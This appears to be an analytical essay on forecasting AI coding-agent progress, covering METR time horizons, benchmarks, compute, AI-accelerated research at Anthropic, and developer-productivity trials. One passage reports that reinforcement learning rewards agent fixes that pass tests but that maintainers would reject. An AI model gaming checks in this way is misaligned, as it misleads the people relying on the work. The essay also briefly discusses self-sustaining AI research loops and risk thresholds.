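The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already imprecise. The top of its confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate on the old tasks, and 2.3 times with 17 more long tasks included. In February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon after the March correction is about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. According to Cotra, Opus 4.5 had come out two and a half months earlier with a horizon of about five hours. Progress between the two models could therefore range from almost none, if the newer model's true horizon is at the bottom of its interval, to nearly four doublings in ten weeks, if it is at the top.

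Before the March correction, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14 and a half hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed it to eight hours or 20.

Cotra nevertheless estimated that agent capabilities were doubling roughly every 3.5 months in early 2026, compared with every 212 days from 2019 to 2025, according to *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*. Lee was more doubtful, and wrote in April that the apparent acceleration of the last few months might be real or might be a statistical artifact, and the suite could no longer be used to determine which.

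In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It put the model's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", which is about as much as its task suite could establish, since longer measurements are unreliable. The chart was also becoming less complete. As of May METR had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it warns readers not to treat the chart as a full record of the most capable models.

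Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee points out that many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs for a month to attempt one. A failed attempt costs about as much and isn't counted when estimating how long the task takes people.

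### The update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next round of measurements on 20 November 2026, writing in the title that capabilities are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". The new task suite (TH2) adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old suite, as well as more open-ended work. Citing The Information's account of the results, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

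A doubling time of 3.6 months is nearly twice as fast as the seven months in the original paper. Newsroom America writes that the original plot showed a doubling every four months, which would make the change small, but four months is roughly what METR found in January 2026 for models since 2023. The 3.6-month doubling time is slower than the 89 days METR found for models since 2024.

The date when models reached a 40-hour horizon, or one work week, gives a separate check on the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, and going from 12 hours to 40 takes 1.74 doublings. At 212 days (about seven months) per doubling, models would reach 40 hours in February 2027. At 131 days they would reach it in September 2026, and at 3.6 months in August 2026. In April, Lee extrapolated at six or seven months per doubling and expected week-long tasks some time in 2027 and month-long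 ones in 2028. Models reached week-long tasks before 2027, which counts against the seven-month rate but doesn't distinguish between the two faster ones.

But the 12-hour and work-week horizons come from different task suites, and the January revision alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the November revision did the same for GPT-6 Astra, its horizon on the old tasks would have been about 26 hours, which even the seven-month trend would have reached by the end of September. The 12-hour starting point is also very uncertain. The 3.6-month doubling time is better evidence of speed than the arrival at a work week, because it was fitted to many models on one suite.

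If that rate continues, agents would go from a week of human work to a month (160 hours) in two doublings, or a little over seven months, reaching it around the middle of 2027. Tasks that long are far beyond the lengths at which anyone has timed many people. Nguyen and Fithian also found that multiplying task length by the same factor can be harder at some lengths than at others, which is a reason to expect surprises.

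### Work that calls for judgment

The 3.6-month doubling time applies mostly to tasks with a checkable result. According to Faisal, no model met the standard on judgment tasks, such as designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments.

A pass-or-fail verdict like that is easy to over-interpret, because a design that was nearly good enough counts the same as a worthless one. It also doesn't measure the rate of improvement. Early models failed every software task longer than a minute, so a pass-or-fail verdict on hour-long tasks would have shown no progress for years, even while the models' time horizon was doubling.

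METR had already begun to use this kind of task in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release (METR, 2026). It had ten business days of access and wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. One of its five tasks was a low-budget version of a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where performance is measured mostly by time. Another, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, uses a dataset of conceptual arguments that people have rated. Researchers can compare a model's opinion of an argument with these ratings, which makes judgment partly measurable. But the raters may be wrong or disagree, so the ratings can't verify a judgment in the way that a passing test could.

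Faisal reports that OpenAI has found the same gap in its own data between work that can be checked and work that relies heavily on judgment. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks. A startup should therefore apply the 3.6-month rate only to the parts of its product whose output a program can check.

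### SWE-bench

Other measures can show whether the fast growth is limited to METR's tasks. SWE-bench, the most familiar one for coding, is a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. When researchers at Princeton released it in October 2023, the best model fixed about 2% of the bugs. A year later Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 49% of a cleaned-up subset called SWE-bench Verified. In the comments on tdo's post, Aaron Staley puts the best score at about 64% in spring 2025 and 75% that August. By the end of the year the leading models scored just above 80%.

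The gains shrink as the scores approach 100%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that progress is slowing. Going from 64% to 75% is a gain of 11 percentage points and raises the odds of success from 1.8 to 3. Raising the odds by the same factor again brings the score to about 84%, a gain of only nine points, and the next such step adds six. Beyond some point, the remaining failures also include bugs with faulty tests or ambiguous descriptions, and the score then reflects the benchmark's defects more than the models' ability.

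SWE-bench's tasks come from different people and projects than METR's, and its scores don't depend on how long anyone took, so errors in METR's human times can't affect them. To that extent, SWE-bench is independent evidence that agents improved very quickly from 2023 to 2025. But its tasks are also self-contained software tasks that tests can score, which is the kind of work labs train for most directly. Its scores are percentages, which have no doubling time, so they can't confirm any particular rate.

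### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks to rate models on one scale. Epoch AI can add new benchmarks as old ones saturate, so scores can keep rising. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

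A point on the ECI scale has no everyday meaning, but points can be roughly converted to time horizons. If the best horizon doubles every 131 days while the best ECI score rises 14 points a year, one doubling corresponds to about five points, which is the gap between those two models. Naam describes a similar reconstruction that gives the leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. This converted figure shouldn't count as a second measurement, because it assumes that the old link between the two scales still holds at task lengths that METR's suite could no longer check.

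Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the main estimate from METR's early November 2026 study of AI research at Anthropic. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on the ECI about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). Time horizons don't show a comparable change. METR's doubling time for models since 2024 was already 89 days in January, and in November it was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The two series don't strictly contradict each other, because they cover different models and METR changed its tasks in between. But the faster ECI gains aren't a reason for a founder to halve the doubling time of the horizon.

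A single scale also averages out differences between models. Jaeho Lee calculates separate scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A company that builds coding agents could pick the wrong model if it looks only at the overall score.

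High scores also don't establish how useful the models are. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, some of its own real work tasks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Where the acceleration does not appear

Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the several measures of ability it examined. All three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where labs can use reinforcement learning most easily because they can check answers automatically. Epoch AI found no acceleration in a fourth measure, WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without external tools.

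WeirdML is a useful comparison because its problems are about machine learning, but labs have not recently focused on its setup in training. If models were improving equally fast at everything, the acceleration should appear there too. But Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before labs began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, so it could easily miss a real change of pace. The result is some evidence that the acceleration is narrow, but I would not call it strong.

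METR's results for other fields support a milder conclusion, since it found similar exponential trends outside software, though with horizons of very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR measured these trends on different tasks from the main chart but with the same method, so Witkin's objections apply to them too. If the trends are roughly right, a startup in another field could expect agents' horizons to grow fast from a much lower starting point. If the horizon there were 100 times shorter than in software, agents would be 6.6 doublings behind, which is about two years at 3.6 months per doubling and almost four at 212 days.

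The series that differs most from METR's comes from OpenAI, which has estimated the length of task its models can complete in its own research. Naam finds that this horizon, measured at 80% success, grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. But five months is a short period, about as long as the stretch of 2025 in which GPT-5 made it seem that little had changed.

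## What drives the growth, and what could slow it or speed it up

Any reason to expect another doubling has to come from how labs improve models, not from a line fitted to past horizons. People who accept the same measurements disagree about those improvements. Some think the fast growth since 2024 is partly a one-off gain that will run out, while others think AI has begun to speed up AI research.

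### Four inputs to a better agent

Labs can improve a coding agent in four main ways. They can use more training compute, by adding chips or training for longer. They can find better algorithms, which reach the same result with less computation. They can do more reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. And they can let the model use more computation at run time, by writing out longer reasoning or making more attempts.

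Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress are less comparable than their similar values suggest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed for a given result to halve. Epoch AI's figure of 8 months is for training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed 6 months. Gundlach and colleagues calculated 7½ months from the falling price of open models.

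Another study by Gundlach and colleagues matters more for forecasts because it suggests that algorithms and compute are not fully separate inputs. They retrained older model designs with and without individual innovations. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the innovations the study could account for made training 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes that depend on scale, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 from changes that work at any scale. If that is right, much algorithmic progress helps only while compute keeps growing.

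A comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, suggests how much reinforcement learning can add. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the two were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training, yet GPT-4o scored 127 on the ECI and o3 scored 149. The best ECI score takes about 19 months to rise by 22 points. Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning, though run-time computation also contributed, since o3 writes out its reasoning at length before it answers.

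Extra computation at run time helps only up to a point. Codex solved far more problems with 100 attempts than with one, but agents eventually stop finding anything new with more attempts, and people have usually used large budgets better than agents have.

### Splitting the growth between compute and algorithms

Tadepalli uses the estimate from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) that algorithmic progress supplied 46% of the growth in time horizons and growth in compute supplied the other 54%. This split doesn't count reinforcement learning separately. The method presumably falls under algorithmic progress, and the chips used to run it under compute.

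If horizons double every 129 days, they double 2.83 times a year, which makes them 7.1 times as long. Better algorithms account for 1.30 of those doublings and more compute for 1.53. Alone, better algorithms would multiply the horizon by about 2.5 in a year, and more compute would multiply it by about 2.9.

Now suppose that compute growth halves, so that compute which used to quadruple every year only doubles. Algorithms still supply 0.46 of the old pace, but compute supplies only 0.27, for a total of 0.73. In general, if T is the old doubling time, s the algorithmic share and c the fraction of its old growth rate that compute keeps,

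**new doubling time = T / (s + (1 − s) × c)**

and 129/0.73 is about 177 days. Tadepalli allows for an algorithmic share anywhere from 0.31 to 0.71, which changes the answer considerably:

| Algorithmic share | Doubling time if compute growth halves | Doubling time if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 197 days | 416 days |
| 0.46 | 177 days | 280 days |
| 0.71 | 151 days | 182 days |

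At 177 days per doubling, agents would take about two years and seven months to go from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks, instead of just under two years. A startup with two years of funding would then run out of money about seven months before agents reached 40-hour tasks.

The formula assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace when compute growth slows. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress, so that progress slows too. They derive that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth from the fact that both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Halving compute growth would then double the horizon's doubling time from 129 days to 258, and the 40-hour task would be three years and nine months away. With OpenAI's compute projection, their model predicts that agents will complete month-long tasks at 80% success seven years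 later than a simple extrapolation of the trend suggests.

The evidence for that forecast is thin. Two quantities that each grew steadily for six years will look proportional whatever the link between them, and Whitfill and colleagues describe their experimental support as limited. They also assume that AI can't speed up research without limit on a fixed supply of chips. The 177-day and 258-day figures are best read as the ends of a range, with the lower applying if algorithms don't depend on compute at all and the higher if they depend on it completely.

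### Why growth could slow

Compute growth could slow because bigger purchases take longer to arrive. Epoch AI estimates the delay at each level of spending. A lab that needs less than $30 million of computing can rent chips almost at once. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and a $10 billion to $30 billion data centre or power plant takes two to three. At around $300 billion, the constraint becomes building new chip factories, which takes four to five years. The wait between tenfold increases therefore grows, even if investors are willing to pay for them.

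Reinforcement learning may also have given labs a one-time gain. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the first reasoning models and the labs' growing use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reached broadly the same conclusions after adjusting for frequent model releases, which can make progress look faster than it is.

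Suppose a lab uses 99 units of compute on pretraining and one on reinforcement learning. Doing ten times as much reinforcement learning takes nine more units, which adds only 9% to the total. The next tenfold increase takes reinforcement learning to 100 units and nearly doubles the total. The one after that would multiply the total by more than five. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

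A temporary burst of this kind still leaves a lasting gain. If horizons double every 3.6 months for two years and then every seven months again, they stay about nine times longer than under the old trend, and later milestones arrive nearly two years early. But the time between milestones returns to what it was before the burst. Going from week-long to month-long tasks would then take 14 months, while a founder who expected the faster pace to continue would have planned for seven.

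METR's November 2026 figure of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown so far, but it is fitted to many models, so a change in the last few months would barely affect it.

The quality of the training signal is a third factor that could slow progress. Reinforcement learning requires scoring an agent's work, and when that takes judgment, labs have to rely on human or AI judges, who may disagree or be wrong. The signal is imperfect even in software. METR reports in *Notes*, its list of rougher research updates, that maintainers would not accept roughly half of the test-passing SWE-bench fixes written by recent agents. Training that rewards only passing tests rewards those fixes as much as the good ones. More compute doesn't remove this problem, so horizons on checkable tasks could keep doubling while agents improve more slowly at other tasks.

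### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main reason to expect faster growth is that AI now does part of the work of building AI. METR investigated how far this has gone at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

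Most of the published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Its scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

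METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, when the speed-up began. The models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

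Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could accelerate other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic. One member of its team declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

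The estimate was higher than some well-informed people had predicted. For example, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

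The public scores also fit explanations in which AI plays little part. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, separates the ECI scores by company. The rate of improvement of OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while that of Anthropic's models rose by a similar factor only in late 2025. Since each company sped up only once, Anthropic may simply have got the large gain from reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

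dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or may have used an unusually large amount of compute in one round of training. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which hints at a much larger model.

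The late arrival of reinforcement learning is hard to rule out as an explanation for the acceleration on public evidence alone. But METR judges, based on data it can't publish, that AI now causes most of the acceleration. The two explanations have opposite implications for a startup, because a gain from reinforcement learning should eventually run out, while a gain from AI doing research could grow.

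### OpenAI's pretraining losses

OpenAI's figures give a second, narrower view of progress inside a lab. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts the next fragment of a text it has not seen. If the model assigned probability p to the fragment that came next, its loss on that fragment is −ln p, and the pretraining loss is the average of these losses over the whole text. Perplexity is e raised to that average, so a model that always gave the right fragment a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4.

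Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published these losses for OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most other methods only harness the intelligence that comes from this kind of prediction. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the 13 models, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

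The recent drop in loss does not mean that coding agents are about to improve seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the measured time horizon rose about 90-fold, from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Horizons can evidently grow quickly while pretraining loss barely changes, so the recent drop can't be converted into a new doubling time.

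The drop may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it produced a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the loss fell suddenly because OpenAI used a backlog of human work and chips all at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the default explanation unless a better one emerges. OpenAI may also have changed how it splits text into tokens from one model to the next, which would make their losses harder to compare, and gw concedes that the test set is small.

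In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan finds loss useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it does not measure the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows.

OpenAI's losses show a break that does not appear in the broad capability indexes. On 5 December, METR offered the hypothesis that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If a model with a much better loss gained less from thinking at length, its advantage would shrink on tests that let every model think.

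### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted parts.

Researchers improve algorithms, but progress also depends on other inputs, such as compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast as before for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. If algorithms account for 0.46 of progress, the required speed-up would be 1 + 1/0.46, or about 3.2 times.

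Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

**pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)**

If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the pace of research takes nine times the labour, so Cotra's range of 2 to 3 times the pace requires 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the speed-up needed at present is about 10 times. This is much more demanding than having ten times as many staff, because it is as if every researcher had ten working days for each calendar day.

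The answer depends heavily on METR's starting figure, which is uncertain. With an algorithmic share of 0.46, and before accounting for easy discoveries running out, overall progress at 1.3 times the old rate would require less than 3 times the labour, while progress at 3 times the old rate would require almost 30 times the labour.

Other evidence on Anthropic's productivity is less rigorous. Cotra mentions informal reports from staff of a 12-fold speed-up, which fits well but relies on staff judging their own productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer contributes per day, and says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. When Mythos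 was new, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold speed-up across all of a researcher's activities very unlikely, but METR's later assessment makes it considerably easier to believe.

### Whether the loop would feed itself

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. For that to happen, better models have to add research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort, and that effort has to improve the models further by a large enough margin.

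Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the link from better models to more labour, but only somewhat strengthen the link from labour to research effort. Labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute. This counts against the view that compute is already the bottleneck, though a shortage could still come later. The link from effort back to better models looks a little stronger. Davidson expects automation to make progress two to three times faster even if it never becomes self-sustaining.

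Tadepalli tries to calculate whether the loop can sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. For that to happen, AI has to learn to do more kinds of research task and also do more work per unit of compute. If AI gets more efficient only at tasks it can already do, the tasks left to people will slow down the rest. If it learns new kinds of task but gets no more efficient, the same chips have to be divided among more tasks.

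Tadepalli estimates a return to research effort for both efficiency and capability, and each has to be above 1. The return on efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research staff, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The return on capability is 3.45, based on METR's time horizons and the assumption that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli cautions against reading this as a probability.

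In Tadepalli's model, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself, while knowing the exact growth rate of horizons would remove almost none. METR's chart is therefore a poor guide to this question, even if it is useful for judging when an agent can finish a given task. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which Davidson still finds the most plausible bottleneck.

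### Growth that is faster than exponential

A self-sustaining loop would make horizons grow faster than exponentially, meaning their doubling time would keep shrinking. Todd mentions that this could also happen if AI is learning general skills that carry over from shorter tasks to longer ones.

Suppose the first doubling takes T days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is then

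**T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T**

If the horizon first doubles in 129 days and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 1,290 days, or about three and a half years. An infinite horizon is possible only in the sense that an agent might succeed at a task of any length. Nothing in the model justifies expecting doubling times to keep shrinking by 10% for that long.

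Over a startup's usual planning period, accelerating growth differs only modestly from ordinary exponential growth. Going from one-hour to 40-hour tasks takes about 22.5 months if every doubling takes 129 days, and about 18 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. A single fall in the doubling time, such as the one in 2024, could come from a one-off gain from reinforcement learning. A feedback loop would shorten the doubling time repeatedly, and detecting that would take several more doublings measured on the same tasks.

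## Controlled experiments with developers and reviewers

Longer time horizons don't necessarily mean that programmers finish their work sooner. An agent that can do a job saves no time if explaining the job and checking the result takes as long as doing it by hand. The best way to find out whether AI saves time is a randomized trial, in which researchers choose at random who may use AI, or on which tasks, so that the two groups shouldn't differ systematically in any other way.

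In an early and much-quoted trial, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a basic HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, cut the time this took by 55.8%, according to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026). But the programmers had only one small task and could see the tests their program had to pass, and Copilot's model had probably learned from many similar programs.

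### Sixteen developers in their own projects

METR ran its early 2025 trial under nearly the opposite conditions. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

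Each developer listed real jobs their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed on that job. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. If it wasn't, the developer couldn't use even AI autocomplete. The developers recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on corrections a reviewer asked for.

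They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Because they had defined each task before the coin toss, they could not make AI look productive by splitting one job into three or writing longer code. Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

**average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden − 1**

and it came out at +19%, so the developers were slower with AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the coin tosses had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the 19% figure allows for that by using the developers' own forecasts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. The slowdown may therefore have been very small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the large speed-up that everyone expected.

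| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes two hours without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% | 1 h 13 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% | 1 h 14 |
| The developers, beforehand | −24% | 1 h 31 |
| The developers, afterwards | −20% | 1 h 36 |
| Measured | +19% | 2 h 23 |

The developers had a good idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6 in both groups). But they misjudged the effect of AI, and many hours of using it hardly changed their minds.

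### Why AI slowed them down

The screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They were also idle slightly more often.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The AI tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up the code. The projects were large and complex. They also depended on unwritten knowledge that the AI didn't have. The developers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of issue they knew best. They were also too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it when working by hand would have been quicker.

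METR had earlier found that contractors were far slower on its code than the people who maintained it, which also suggests that familiarity matters. An agent that can match a newcomer may be little help to a developer who already knows what to change.

Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and there was no clear improvement during developers' first 30 to 50 hours with it. Becker and colleagues still list poor use of the tools as an open question, and they warn that comparisons within such a small group can only suggest causes.

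The sixteen participants worked on mature projects they knew intimately, so they were not typical programmers. Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The study also used tools from February to June 2025. The best time horizons were around an hour at the start of that period and about a work week in November 2026, so the 19% slowdown can't be assumed to hold for current agents.

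### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers, but has lost confidence in the method. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers no longer wanted to take part because they would have to do some of their work without AI.

METR (2026) has data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. AI shortened the work by an estimated 18% for those ten (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include zero effect.

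Both estimates are probably too low, because developers also withheld some tasks. Between 30% and 50% said they did this because they didn't want to risk having to do the tasks without AI. One reported avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 27%, but if the developer keeps those four out of the trial, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

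The bias may be smaller than that. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speed-up of about 6% in METR's data and gets 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. The adjustment uses assumptions chosen to favour AI, so 20% is not a best guess.

Other problems are harder to correct for. METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers regardless of their views on AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some developers ran an agent on one task while working on another, and then couldn't say how long either had taken.

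METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. This is likely, but the conclusion relies partly on developers' own reports, and the data give little idea of how large the speedup is. The developers' reluctance to give up AI is also weak evidence of a speedup, since people may refuse to work without a tool because it makes their day easier. In the first trial, many kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed the group down, and some said it made the work less effort.

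### How fast people feel

These trials are needed because developers can't reliably judge their own speed. In the first METR trial, developers felt faster but were measurably slower, a gap of about 40 percentage points. *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören* (Thomas, 2026), a German blog post that reviews the evidence, describes a similar mismatch at a large software company. Over three weeks, Copilot made no measurable difference to the number of code changes or the time they took, yet 84% of participants reported positive changes in their daily work. Three weeks may have been too short to detect a small effect.

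People now report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

Gains in speed and gains in value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week without AI. But if the dashboard is barely worth having, the researcher has gained much less than a week of useful work.

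Even the value figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

On the other hand, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, so most evidently believe what they say. The true gain may well have grown since early 2025, too. But a founder who asks customers whether a coding agent makes them faster will mostly learn whether they like using it.

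### Larger trials

Before agents became common, three companies gave randomly chosen developers access to an AI tool that completes code. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines the results for 4,867 developers and finds that those using the tool finished 26% more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more, as one would expect if AI helps developers less when they already know the code.

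The outcome was the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), which can rise if people submit smaller ones. Google avoided that problem by timing its developers on a set task. Thomas reports that the developers took 96 minutes with AI and 114 without, though the confidence interval was again wide.

A much larger trial took place in August 2026 at an Indian IT company. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) assigned 6,806 employees to work without AI, with Copilot limited to a weaker Claude model, or with Copilot that also offered stronger Claude models. Everyone had seven hours for 14 tasks. The registry entry contains no results because the researchers registered the design before any were available.

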